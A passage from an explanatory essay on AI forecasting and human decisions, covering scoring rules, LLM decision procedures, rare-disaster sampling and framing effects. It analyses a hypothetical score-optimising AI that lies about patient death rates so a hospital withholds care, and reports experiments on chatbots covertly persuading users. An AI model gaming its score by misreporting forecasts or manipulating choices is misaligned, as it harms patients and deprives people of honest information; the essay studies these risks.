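| 90% | Yes | 20 | 0.65 |
| 70% | No | 90 | 0.13 |
| 20% | No | 90 | 0.58 |

A forecast of exactly 70 per cent, the highest that doesn't trigger extra care, gets the best score. An AI that optimises its score would therefore result in 70 more deaths per 100 patients than one that predicts 90 per cent. Weather services don't have this problem because gritting a road doesn't change the temperature they forecast.

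The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. An honest AI would forecast that 20 per cent of patients would die with extra care and 90 per cent without it. The hospital would provide the care, and the AI's expected score would be 0.16. If the AI instead claims that 95 per cent would die even with extra care, the hospital withholds the care and scores only the 90 per cent forecast, and the expected score improves to 0.09. The lie helps the AI's score because a 90 per cent chance is easier to predict than a 20 per cent chance. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that, with a single forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee honest forecasts and also let the decision-maker always choose the preferred action.

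There are ways around that result, but they have drawbacks. The hospital could sometimes choose at random, which would mean withholding care from patients it expects to die. It could also reward the AI according to how good the outcome is, but then it would have to write down its values in full, and the AI would have a stake in the outcome, which separating probabilities from utilities was supposed to prevent.

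Hudson's remedy is to have two or more predictors compete. If the hospital takes action a and sees outcome o, predictor i receives

$$S_i = s(p_{i,a}, o) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} s(p_{j,a}, o)$$

where n is the number of predictors and s is a proper score, with higher numbers better. Each predictor gains only by being more accurate than its rivals about the action that the hospital takes. Steering the hospital towards an easy case brings no advantage, because the case is equally easy for everyone.

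Suppose two predictors both claim that 95 per cent would die with extra care, and the hospital uses the more favourable forecast for each action. If one predictor switches to the honest 20 per cent, the hospital provides the care. The honest predictor's expected Brier score is then 0.16 and its rival's is about 0.72, so the honest predictor does better by 0.56. A predictor that exaggerates the benefits of a bad action also loses, because the hospital takes that action and discovers the error. Hudson proves that under this arrangement the hospital always chooses its preferred action when the predictors' strategies are stable.

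The proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities and cares only about its score. If they all make the same mistake, competition won't reveal it. The incentive to be honest is also weaker for actions that the hospital doesn't take, although a person comparing the options will want good forecasts for those too. Hudson tested the method only in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. In that simulation, competitive training improved forecast accuracy and the resulting decisions, and it removed manipulation that a model had already learned.

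### What would repair the faults

Averaging repeated answers is the easiest fix, but it removes only errors that vary from one answer to the next. It should help GLM, whose gaps mostly changed with the wording, much more than Gemini, whose gaps were as large on average but tended to persist. For GPT-OSS-120B, Andrews and Sarkar found only a modest benefit, because 95 per cent of its answers were identical in all five attempts. A fixed correction wouldn't remove the persistent errors either, since those Potash found mostly differ from question to question.

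Someone can also adjust a model's contradictory probabilities afterwards. In the stock example, raising the probabilities of the two narrow ranges by 0.0111 each and lowering that of the wide range by the same amount makes the three consistent. This improves the sum of their Brier scores by about 0.0004, whatever the return turns out to be. If the gap between the wide range's probability and the sum of the narrow ones were 0.6 instead of 0.033, the same method would improve the sum of the scores by 0.12. Restoring coherence therefore helps very inconsistent models much more than good ones, whose scores barely change.

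Asking related questions together reduced the guaranteed profit far more than averaging did. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events at once, the profit fell almost to zero. But they tried this with only one model and one kind of question, and an overseer seldom knows in advance every question people will later ask. Andrews and Sarkar suggest training models to consider related events even when asked about only one, using the guaranteed profit as a penalty. This training doesn't require known outcomes, so it could cover blocked actions and distant catastrophes. It would also have to reward accuracy, because a forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent is perfectly coherent. Andrews and Sarkar haven't yet trained a model this way, and LawZero's plan to train Scientist AI for consistency is also untested.

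A more thorough solution is to derive every answer from one joint model, which assigns a probability to each combination of outcomes. Weather ensembles already do this. The probabilities of ice, snow and both come from counting the same 50 forecasts, so they can't contradict one another. Dividing ice into ice with snow and ice without snow also doesn't change its total probability. Outside weather forecasting, such a model is difficult to build for events with few records and no equations to describe them.

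A joint model can still give the wrong forecast for a decision. The battery table is a coherent joint distribution of production line, charging method and result, and it gives slow charging a success rate of 59.8 per cent. Calculating the right figure for the decision, 52.6 per cent, requires knowing that the production line influenced the technicians' choice and that nothing else affected both that choice and the result. The table doesn't contain that information, and checking its probabilities for consistency wouldn't provide it.

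## A language-model decision procedure: computing the expected value

Even with good forecasts and an agreed loss for every outcome, someone has to multiply each outcome's probability by its loss and add the results. That is easy for the three or four outcomes in most of the examples so far. In *DeLLMa*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024; published at ICLR 2025) had language models work through decisions that depend on many unknowns at once. The models they tested are now several generations old, but the problems in their procedure don't depend on the model.

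### Four steps to a decision

Suppose a farmer wants to earn as much as possible next year and asks a language model which fruit to plant. The model first lists factors that could affect the answer, such as the weather and consumer demand, and gives each factor a few possible values. A scenario consists of one value for every factor.

In the second step, the model rates each value on a scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". A program converts the ratings into probabilities and multiplies them to get the probability of a whole scenario. Multiplying is correct only if the factors are independent, which Liu and colleagues assume to keep the calculation simple.

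The third step produces the utilities. The program draws 64 scenarios at random, according to their probabilities, and pairs each one with every fruit. The language model ranks these pairs, 32 at a time, by how well they serve the farmer's goal. For example, it might rank avocados in a dry year above pears in a dry year. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model then turns the rankings into utilities, which are higher for pairs that win more of their comparisons.

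Finally, the program averages the utilities for each fruit and recommends the fruit with the highest average. It evaluates every fruit on the same 64 scenarios, so no fruit gets a higher average just because its scenarios had better weather.

### Results on fruit and shares

In the first test, the model read a US Department of Agriculture report from September 2021 and had to pick the fruit whose price times yield would be highest the following year. In the second, it read two years of monthly share prices and had to pick the share that would gain most in December 2023. Each test had 120 problems, one for each way to choose two or more options from seven.

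Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DecisionFlow*, later ran the same tests with a rival method and a newer model, GPT-4o. The table combines results from both papers and gives the share of problems in which each method chose the best option:

| Method | Fruit | Shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing at random | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-4, direct answer | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | 38.3% | 23.3% |
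| o1-preview, direct question | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4 with DeLLMa, best results | 73.3% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning | 56.7% | 24.2% |
| GPT-4o with DeLLMa, better version | 44.2% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4o with DecisionFlow | 76.7% | 64.7% |

DeLLMa more than doubled GPT-4's accuracy, but GPT-4o did worse with it on average than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The 120 fruit problems are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all depend on one ranking of seven fruits in one year. The best fruit is an option in 63 of them, so a method that always picks it when it is available gets at least 52.5 per cent right.

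The forecasts seem to have contributed little. When Liu and colleagues replaced GPT-4's probabilities with equal ones, its accuracy on the fruit problems fell from 60.0 to 58.3 per cent, a difference of two problems. Gemini 1.5 lost about as much, and Claude 3 lost eight percentage points. GPT-4's accuracy must have come mostly from the rankings. To rank avocados above pears in a dry year, a model has to predict what each would earn, so DeLLMa's "utilities" contain forecasts that nobody checks for calibration.

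### Who supplies the utilities

The farmer gives DeLLMa only a goal in words, and the model works out the utilities. To check these, the researchers compared the model's pairwise preferences with their own. They agreed with the models 65 to 70 per cent of the time and with one another 77.5 per cent of the time. The agreement with the models is fairly high, but the goal was to maximise revenue, which leaves little room for different values. A farmer with large debts might prefer a crop with lower average revenue and no risk of ruin, and the model would not learn this from the stated goal.

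In DecisionFlow, too, the model infers the utilities. It lists attributes of each option, weights them, drops the unimportant ones and adds up the scores. These scores combine any probabilities with the values, so a user can't easily replace one without affecting the other.

*PlanU* (2025) tests several such methods on a much simpler choice. Stock A returns 0.9 for certain, while stock B returns 1 with a 60 per cent chance and otherwise nothing. B's expected return is 0.6, so A is better, but DeLLMa and the other existing methods did poorly. One method simulated B several times and kept only the most frequent result, which made B look certain to return 1. Ordinary code can calculate expected returns reliably, so there is little reason to leave the calculation to a language model.

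Some systems from 2026 leave more of the work to people. In an example from *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), the model is told that a precaution costs 50 and that the event would cost 300, so it has to supply only the probability. *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (2026) proposes making the choice with a separate, visible rule, so that engineers can tell whether a failure came from the information or from the rule.

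*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) gets the utilities by questioning the user. The system, tested on investment advice, keeps 200 candidate sets of weights for factors such as risk and fees. Each set ranks the available portfolios. The system asks the question it expects to do most to settle the ranking, updates its confidence in each set, and repeats. Users can choose between portfolios, rule some out or explain themselves in their own words.

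GUIDE gave better recommendations after a few questions than earlier methods did, but the investors in the tests were simulated. It also starts with survey answers from people similar to the user, so someone who answers only two or three questions may get a recommendation that depends mostly on other people's utilities.

### A million scenarios

Twenty yes-or-no factors make 1,048,576 scenarios. A computer can add a million numbers quickly, but something has to produce a probability and a loss for each scenario under each action. At one cent per scenario, that would cost over $10,000 per action, and with 40 factors there would be over a trillion scenarios.

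If the total loss is the sum of the losses from each harm, calculating the expected loss from 20 harms takes only 20 probabilities, even if the harms tend to occur together. *UtilityMax Prompting* (2026) builds on this idea. The user writes the utility as a formula, and the model estimates the average of one uncertain quantity at a time. The method works only if those averages are enough to calculate the expected utility.

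When harm is the product of two quantities, those quantities are often correlated, and multiplying their averages then gives the wrong expected harm. Suppose the harm from a chemical leak is the number of people exposed times the severity of their injuries. On a calm day, the leak reaches one person with severity 1, and on a windy day it reaches nine people with severity 9. If calm and windy days are equally likely, the expected harm is (1 + 81)/2 = 41, but multiplying the average number of people by the average severity gives 5 × 5 = 25.

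When no shortcut is available, a program can estimate the sum from a random sample of scenarios, as DeLLMa does. Sampling works well for ordinary outcomes.

### Disasters that a sample misses

Suppose an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster with a loss of 1,000,000. The disaster adds 100 to the expected loss. The chance that a sample of 1,000 scenarios contains no disaster at all is

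$$(1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.905$$

About 90 per cent of such samples therefore give the disaster's contribution as 0. A sample with one disaster gives 1,000, ten times the true value of 100, so no sample of this size can give an answer close to it. DeLLMa's 64 scenarios would miss the disaster more than 99 per cent of the time. A 95 per cent chance of including it at least once requires about 30,000 scenarios, and estimating its contribution to within roughly 10 per cent requires about a million.

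Statisticians deal with this by importance sampling, which draws the important scenarios more often than they would occur and gives each one less weight to compensate. The program could make one scenario in ten a disaster and give each disaster a thousandth of its normal weight. A sample of 1,000 would then contain about 100 disasters, and the estimate would usually be within about 10 per cent of the right answer.

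But the program needs at least a rough estimate of the losses to choose which scenarios to sample. The most efficient sample draws each scenario in proportion to its probability times its loss. There are too many unlikely events to check them all, and if the forecaster's inputs don't show that people would consider a leak of medical records disastrous, it has no basis for singling out leaks.

This is a fairly mild breach of the division between probabilities and utilities. The reduced weights cancel out the extra draws, so the losses determine which outcomes the forecaster samples more often without biasing its estimates. People can also give it a list of disasters without saying exactly how bad each would be.

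However, importance sampling can't correct an inaccurate probability, and DeLLMa's assumption of independence can make it greatly underestimate the probability of a disaster. Suppose each of two pumps fails on 1 night in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail on 1 night in 10,000. But if half of each pump's failures come from power cuts that stop both pumps, they fail together on at least 1 night in 200.

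### The best approximation depends on the loss

Importance sampling estimates a sum using a distribution that the forecaster already has. Usually the forecaster has to approximate that distribution too. Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011), in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, showed that the best approximation then depends on people's loss function.

Write p for the exact posterior and q for an approximation. Let R<sub>p</sub>(a) be the expected loss of action a according to p, let a<sub>p</sub> be the best action according to p, and let a<sub>q</sub> be the action that looks best according to q. The cost of relying on q is

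$$d_L(p, q) = R_p(a_q) - R_p(a_p)$$

The extra expected loss from acting on q instead of p is zero whenever q leads to an action that is best according to p, even if q is badly wrong about everything else. If the forecaster can use p itself, the extra loss is zero for every loss function, and Jeffrey's single probability works for everyone. If it can't, the best approximation can depend on the loss function.

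Lacoste-Julien and colleagues describe a nuclear power plant whose operator doesn't know its exact temperature. Shutting down causes a moderate loss, but running the plant above a critical temperature causes a meltdown. The posterior over temperature has a large peak at a safe temperature and a small one near the critical temperature, and the forecaster can only use approximations with a single peak.

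To put numbers on this, suppose there is a 97 per cent chance that the temperature is close to 300 degrees and a 3 per cent chance that it is close to 400. Each peak is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and the critical temperature is 390. Here are three single bell curves that a forecaster might use instead:

| Distribution | Chance of being above 390 | Chance of being between 290 and 310 |
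| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact posterior | 2.9% | 93% |
| Curve that fits the larger peak | Practically 0 | 95% |
| Curve with the posterior's mean and spread | 1 in 2 million | 42% |
| Curve suited to the shutdown decision | 3.6% | 16% |

If a meltdown is 1,000 times as bad as a shutdown, the operator should shut down whenever the chance of being above 390 degrees exceeds 0.1 per cent. The first two curves, which come from standard approximation methods, would lead the operator to keep running, but the third would correctly lead to a shutdown.

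Now suppose an engineer wants to run a test that is safe only between 290 and 310 degrees, and she requires at least an 80 per cent chance that the temperature is in that range. The test meets her requirement under the exact posterior but not under the third curve. No single bell curve gives both people the right answer, because any curve wide enough to put even 0.1 per cent of the probability above 390 puts less than 30 per cent between 290 and 310.

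A standard method that seems to ignore losses can still assume a particular loss function. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues show that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of closeness between distributions, is an instance of their formula. It corresponds to a person whose only task is to report a distribution and who is scored with a logarithmic penalty for errors. Using it favours that person over the plant operator.

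Their experiments were small, and taking losses into account helped most when one kind of mistake was much worse than another. *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cobb, Roberts and Gal, 2018) later applied the idea to neural networks, with examples from medicine and driving. Better approximations reduce the problem, and a forecaster that could use two bell curves would satisfy both the operator and the engineer. But any forecast about the whole world will still involve some approximation, and the errors can do the most harm in forecasts of rare disasters, where a small error in probability can reverse a decision.

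### What human judgment costs

People have limits too. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, point out that economists usually assume people already know their utilities. In the paper's model, people have to work out what an action would be worth in each possible state of the world, one at a time, and this takes effort.

Suppose the director of a clinic can keep the present staff rota, worth 6, or try a new one. The coming flu season is equally likely to be mild or severe. For each kind of season, the new rota is worth either 10 or 0, and she initially gives 10 a 30 per cent chance. Working out the new rota's value for one kind of season takes time, which reduces her eventual gain by a tenth.

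If she doesn't know which season is coming, thinking isn't worth the trouble. Whether she considers one season or is prepared to go on to the second, she can expect about 5.5, so she should just keep the present rota and take 6. If an AI tells her which season is coming, she can think about that one alone and expect

$$0.9 \times (0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 6) \approx 6.5$$

The forecast makes her judgment worth using. Agrawal and colleagues also find that judging another state is worthwhile only if that judgment could change the action. People rely more on safe defaults when the number of possible states grows and forecasts don't improve, but good judgment becomes more valuable if the AI learns to identify more of those states.

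This supports dividing the work, but the model makes the human half look easier than it would be with an AI overseer. The director learns from her AI exactly which season will come. An AI overseer usually gives a probability distribution, so people still have to consider a disaster with a 1 in 10,000 chance.

### What choices reveal about losses

An AI could save people this effort by inferring their losses from their past choices, but choices also depend on beliefs. Suppose a householder will pay up to 50 euros a year for complete protection against flood damage. She may think a flood has a 1 per cent chance and would cost her 5,000 euros, or that it has a 10 per cent chance and would cost her 500.

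An AI with a better forecast has to determine which case applies, because if the true chance is 3 per cent, protection is worth 150 euros to her in the first case and 15 in the second. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) raises the same problem for researchers who try to infer a language model's losses from its decisions.

Further choices can help reveal her probabilities. If she values 1 euro now as much as a ticket that pays 100 euros after a flood, she seems to think the chance of a flood is 1 per cent. But this inference works only if money is worth as much to her after a flood as before one. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that Savage's method of deriving unique probabilities from choices relies on a similar assumption, that the utility of a consequence doesn't depend on the state in which it occurs.

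Richard Jeffrey, who had answered Rudner, later developed a decision theory that does without artificial bets, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. In this theory, people rank prospects with whatever probabilities they actually have. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains that even a complete ranking generally leaves the probabilities and utilities undetermined. Set the scale so that the average utility of everything that could happen is 0. Then choose a number c small enough to keep 1 + cU(A) positive for every prospect A, and define

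$$P'(A) = P(A)\,(1 + cU(A)), \qquad U'(A) = \frac{U(A)}{1 + cU(A)}$$

The new utility is higher whenever the old one is, so every preference stays the same.

An example in *probability is real and value is complex*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concerns a traveller who can go left or right. In "Left World", the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In "Right World", the left path leads to a swamp and the right path to a pleasant village. With c at 0.5, these two sets of numbers describe the same preferences:

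| Prospect | Probability | Utility | New probability | New utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left path, golden city | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Right path, bandits | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
| Left path, swamp | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.67 |
| Right path, village | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |
| Left path overall | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.22 |
| Right path overall | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.4375 | −0.29 |

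The traveller goes left in either case. But suppose an AI knows that the chance of Left World is only 30 per cent, whichever path she takes, and combines this forecast with the utilities it has inferred. With the first set of utilities, it should send her right, because the expected utility is 0.05 for going right and −0.05 for going left. With the second set, it should send her left, because the expected utility is −0.27 for going left and −0.32 for going right. The AI can't determine which set to use from her preferences alone.

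One reply is that there are other ways to find out what she believes. Under the second set of numbers, the chance of Left World is 67 per cent if she goes left and 29 per cent if she goes right, so we could ask her whether she thinks her choice of path is evidence about which world she is in. One commenter on the post also argues that rules for consistent belief can establish probabilities before we consider utilities.

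Researchers studying language models already take this approach. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* asks a model for its probability separately before inferring its losses, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers one underlying belief from several kinds of response. The approach is reasonable for the strongest models, since Yamin and colleagues found that these models' stated probabilities leave out little of the information behind their choices. People's stated probabilities may be less reliable. The Jeffrey–Bolker result is therefore a good reason not to infer losses from behaviour alone, but it is not an objection to asking people for their losses directly.

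In *Policy Alignment*, Abram Demski draws the stronger conclusion that an AI should do what people would want it to do given their own beliefs, rather than combine their utilities with its beliefs. Suppose an AI is confident that a plan will turn out well, people are confident that it will turn out badly, and there is no time to test it. An AI that combines human utilities with its own forecast would carry out the plan against people's wishes.

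A commenter objected that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if its owner would think this foolish. Demski answered that owners who consider the AI reliable about lotteries would approve of its policy of buying such tickets. This seems right, and it means that people have good reason to let the AI's forecasts override their own beliefs where its calibration record is strong, but much less reason where nobody has been able to score its forecasts.

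### How much to tell the forecaster

Giving the forecaster the full loss function would help with both sampling and approximation. But people would have to write the function in advance, and the resulting probabilities might be useless for anything else. For example, the probability curve suited to the shutdown decision gives a 16 per cent chance that the plant is between 290 and 310 degrees, when the correct figure is 93 per cent. Publishing that curve as a temperature forecast would mislead every other user.

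Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks*, offer a partial remedy. They start from an ordinary approximation and correct its predictions afterwards to suit a particular utility function. A forecaster could keep the original approximation for general use and make a separate correction for each user. But if the original has lost the small peak near 400 degrees, a correction based only on it can't restore the peak.

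A forecaster can use a list of disasters to decide which events to focus on, and the list reveals less than a loss function would. Scientist AI's design already does something similar by reserving a minimum share of training questions for the harmful event.

The forecaster can also report bounds. If 1,000 random scenarios contain no disaster, it can report with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of one under its own model is below about 0.3 per cent. With a loss of 1,000,000, the disaster adds between 0 and about 3,000 to the expected loss. That upper bound is low enough to approve an action whose advantage is otherwise 5,000 but not one whose advantage is 500, although the true addition of 100 would justify both.

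*Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a paper on assistants that act on their own initiative, caps the probability of any loss above a certain severity, no matter how large the benefit. This is useful when people can't say how bad a catastrophe would be, though they still have to choose the severity and the cap. A cap of 1 in 1,000 would allow the 1 in 10,000 disaster however terrible it was. Verifying a cap of 1 in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 random scenarios without a disaster.

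The most promising compromise is to ask people only for judgments that could change the decision, as GUIDE is designed to do. Suppose an action would reduce losses by 60 compared with the alternative but add a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. The two options are equally good if the disaster's loss is 600,000. The AI can ask whether the disaster would be worse than that. Someone who puts the loss at 1 million and someone who puts it at 50 million can both answer yes without giving a figure.

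This also works if the forecaster can only give bounds on the probability. If the chance is between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 5,000, the break-even loss is between 300,000 and 3 million. Someone who puts the loss at 50 million should still refuse the action, and someone who puts it at 100,000 should still accept it. Only people whose losses fall between the two bounds need a better forecast. The AI can't ask about a disaster it hasn't considered, so people should add their own to its list before it starts asking questions.

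## Medical choices: the same odds described in different ways

Even when an AI asks people only the questions that could change a decision, the wording of those questions can change the answers. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where doctors and patients already share decisions roughly as researchers propose that AI and people should. The doctor gives the odds of each treatment's possible outcomes, and the patient judges how good or bad those outcomes would be.

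### Surgery or radiation

McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with various chronic illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many patients in 100 would live, and others read how many would die:

| | Surgery | Radiation |
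| --- | --- | --- |
| Alive after treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |
| Dead after treatment | 10 | 0 |
| Dead after one year | 32 | 23 |
| Dead after five years | 66 | 78 |

The last three rows are the first three subtracted from 100. Compared with radiation, surgery kills 10 more patients in 100 straight away but leaves 12 more alive after five years, so patients with different values can reasonably choose differently. The wording shouldn't affect their choice, but in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) report that 18 per cent chose radiation after reading the survival figures and 44 per cent after reading the mortality figures. They suggest this is because cutting the risk of immediate death from 10 per cent to zero seems a bigger improvement than raising the chance of survival from 90 per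 cent to 100.

The wording affected experienced doctors no less than patients. *puzzle surgery or radiation*, which retells the experiment from Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, reports that 84 per cent of the doctors chose surgery when the odds were described in terms of survival, and 50 per cent when they were described in terms of mortality.

Different people read the two versions, so we can't tell which of them would have switched. But if the groups were otherwise alike, the gap between 18 and 44 per cent means that at least 26 people in 100 would choose differently under the two wordings, so whoever wrote the description determined what those people chose.

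McNeil and colleagues also found that more people chose surgery when the descriptions named the treatments than when they didn't. This is less troubling, because a name gives the patient information. A patient who learns that one treatment is surgery may think of pain, or of a surgeon she trusts.

### A disease that threatens 600 people

A year earlier, Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* had reported a larger effect with an imaginary disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group of students chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody, and 72 per cent of them chose the programme with the certain outcome. A second group chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and one with a 1/3 chance that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that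 600 would. Only 22 per cent of them chose the programme with the certain outcome, although both groups had the same two options.

Write L(n) for the loss from n deaths, with L(0) = 0. The majority in the first group chose as if

$$L(400) < \tfrac{2}{3}\,L(600)$$

and the majority in the second group chose as if the reverse were true. An AI that inferred losses from the first group would conclude that 600 deaths are more than 1.5 times as bad as 400. From the second group it would conclude that they are less than 1.5 times as bad, and it would recommend the opposite policy in the next epidemic.

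Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life makes less difference than the one before. The word "saved" prompts readers to count gains from 600 deaths, while "die" prompts them to count losses from none. Suppose, for illustration, that the size of both gains and losses grows with the square root of the number of lives. Measured from 600 deaths, the certain programme is worth √200, or about 14.1, and the gamble is worth a third of √600, or about 8.2, so readers prefer the certain programme. Measured from no deaths, the certain programme is worth −20 and the gamble about −16.3, so they prefer the gamble. Nothing about the disease determines which reference point is right, so the writer's choice of verb sets it for the reader.

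### Misreadings and missing halves

Part of the framing effect in the lung cancer experiment comes from misread numbers rather than from values. *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) repeated the experiment with 150 Italian students, and 81.3 per cent chose surgery with the survival wording, compared with 20.0 per cent with the mortality wording. But many readers of the mortality wording added 10 + 32 + 66 and got 108 deaths among 100 surgical patients, against 101 for radiation. They didn't realise that the 66 deaths by five years included the earlier ones. A second experiment changed the wording to "22 more" deaths by one year and "34 more" by five years, and the framing effect disappeared. Only about 90 students read the new wording, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

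The disease problem has a different flaw. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, and some readers take it to mean at least 200. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested whether this explains the framing effect. The participants were 1,697 American adults, who each made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the traditional wording, they chose the gamble 23.8 per cent of the time when the description was about gains and 47.5 per cent when it was about losses. Earlier studies, most of them small, had suggested that complete descriptions would remove this difference, but DeKay found that they only reduced it.

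The table uses the wording for 600 people, though the percentages combine all four scenarios:

| What the description mentions | Choices of the gamble |
| --- | --- |
| 200 saved, against a 2/3 chance that nobody is saved | 11.3% |
| Every outcome, in terms of people saved | 25.0% |
| Every outcome, in terms of deaths | 34.9% |
| 400 die, against a 1/3 chance that nobody dies | 82.3% |

Every statement in the table is true. An AI could still raise the share of people choosing the gamble from 11 to 82 per cent by selecting which statements to show, and a check for false statements would not detect this. Requiring complete descriptions would remove most of this effect, but the remaining gap of about 10 percentage points is harder to explain by missing information.

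### Relative and absolute risk

A reader can also get the size of a benefit wrong. *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding* used an example in which 4 in 100 untreated patients with gum disease lose several teeth. Treatment reduces that risk by 25 per cent, and treatment with antibiotics reduces it by 50 per cent:

| | No treatment | Treatment | Treatment with antibiotics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
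| Patients in 100 who lose several teeth | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Relative reduction | | 25% | 50% |
| Absolute reduction | | 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 |

Adding antibiotics spares 1 patient in 100 from losing several teeth. Suppose a patient considers that loss 50 times as bad as taking the antibiotics. The expected benefit is then 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 times the burden of taking them, so she should decline. If she thinks the antibiotics spare 25 patients in 100, the expected benefit seems to be 12.5 times the burden, and she will accept, even though her values are the same.

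Many of the dentists in the trial made this mistake. Most misunderstood the benefit in either format, although slightly more got it right with absolute numbers. *Medicines and society* (2025) notes that patients are often less willing to take preventive medicines when they hear the absolute benefit.

A relative reduction on its own leaves out the starting risk, so it isn't an equivalent description of the odds. The log-odds in Scientist AI's guardrail have the same drawback.

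Describing odds in words instead of numbers can mislead patients even more. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 patients on statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. When a side effect was described as "common", they estimated its probability at 34.2 per cent on average, compared with 8.1 per cent when they read the numerical equivalent. For "rare", the averages were 18.0 and 2.1 per cent. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could therefore leave patients with estimates several times too high if it gave its forecasts in words like these.

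### Values that form when someone asks

Many psychologists describe preferences as constructed. Few people have a number in mind for how bad it would be to live with a colostomy, so they work one out when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind. If that is right, there may be no exact loss function for a better question to uncover. The gap that remained in DeKay's experiment supports this view. Macchi and Zulato's result supports the alternative, that people have stable values which bad descriptions stop them from expressing. Both views could easily be right about different people or different choices.

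Framing also affects answers given as numbers. In *The effect of promotional health message framing*, women said they would pay more than twice as much for a mammogram after a message about what they could lose by skipping it as after a message about what they could gain by having it. A health service that used those figures as utilities would assign two very different values to the same scan. By contrast, *Willingness and influencing factors of herpes zoster vaccination intention among Chinese residents* found only a small effect for a shingles vaccine, with the message about losses slightly less persuasive. Because the direction of the effect varies, no standard correction would work for every question.

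The measured utility also depends on the method. Suppose a woman with severe arthritis expects to live another 10 years. In a standard gamble, the kind of interview Ramsey suggested, she might accept at most a 10 per cent risk of death for a cure. Life with arthritis then has a utility of 0.9, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. In a time trade-off, an interviewer asks how many of the 10 years she would give up to spend the rest in full health. If she would give up three, the utility is 0.7.

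She can give both answers sincerely, for instance if she dreads gambling with her life but cares little about her last three years. If a surgeon then offers her a real operation with a 20 per cent risk of death and an 80 per cent chance of a cure, its expected utility is 0.8. An AI should advise her to refuse if it uses the first figure and to accept if it uses the second, so whoever chooses the method can determine which treatment she is advised to have. *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment* (1982) warned that different methods can give inconsistent results even within a single clinical setting.

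### When an AI writes the summary

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested how descriptions supplied by an AI system affect people's attitudes. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, they showed 2,004 people mock search results about disputed health issues. An AI summary that stressed benefits moved attitudes by about 0.25 standard deviations in favour, and one that stressed harms moved them by about 0.27 against. A shift of 0.25 would take an average person to about the 60th percentile. The summaries that stressed harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but those that stressed benefits had no clear effect on either. Some of this influence may be legitimate, since people who learn about a harm have a reason to change their minds.

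The order of the information matters too. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, had 278 people judge products using an AI summary and customer reviews. Whichever they read first anchored their opinions, and only reviews could displace an opinion formed from the other source. Participants said they found the reviews more helpful, and often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them.

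The effects were much larger when the AI was trying to persuade. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people pick an e-book to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one |
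| --- | --- |
| Search engine ranks them near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot lists them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade and hides its intent | 40.7% |

Most of the effect here came from the conversation, and little came from position alone. Labels made no statistically significant difference. Even when the chatbot had no instruction to hide its intent, only 22.3 per cent of people noticed any bias. Most of those who had preferred their book to a dollar still kept it after the researchers told them about the persuasion, as one would expect if the conversation had helped to form a preference.

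Choosing a free book is a minor decision, and people may take more care over cancer treatment. The chatbots were also following instructions to sell, so the experiment is better evidence about an overseer with a stake in the choice than about one that only reports odds. It is also a good reason not to give an overseer such a stake.

### Defaults, additions and removals

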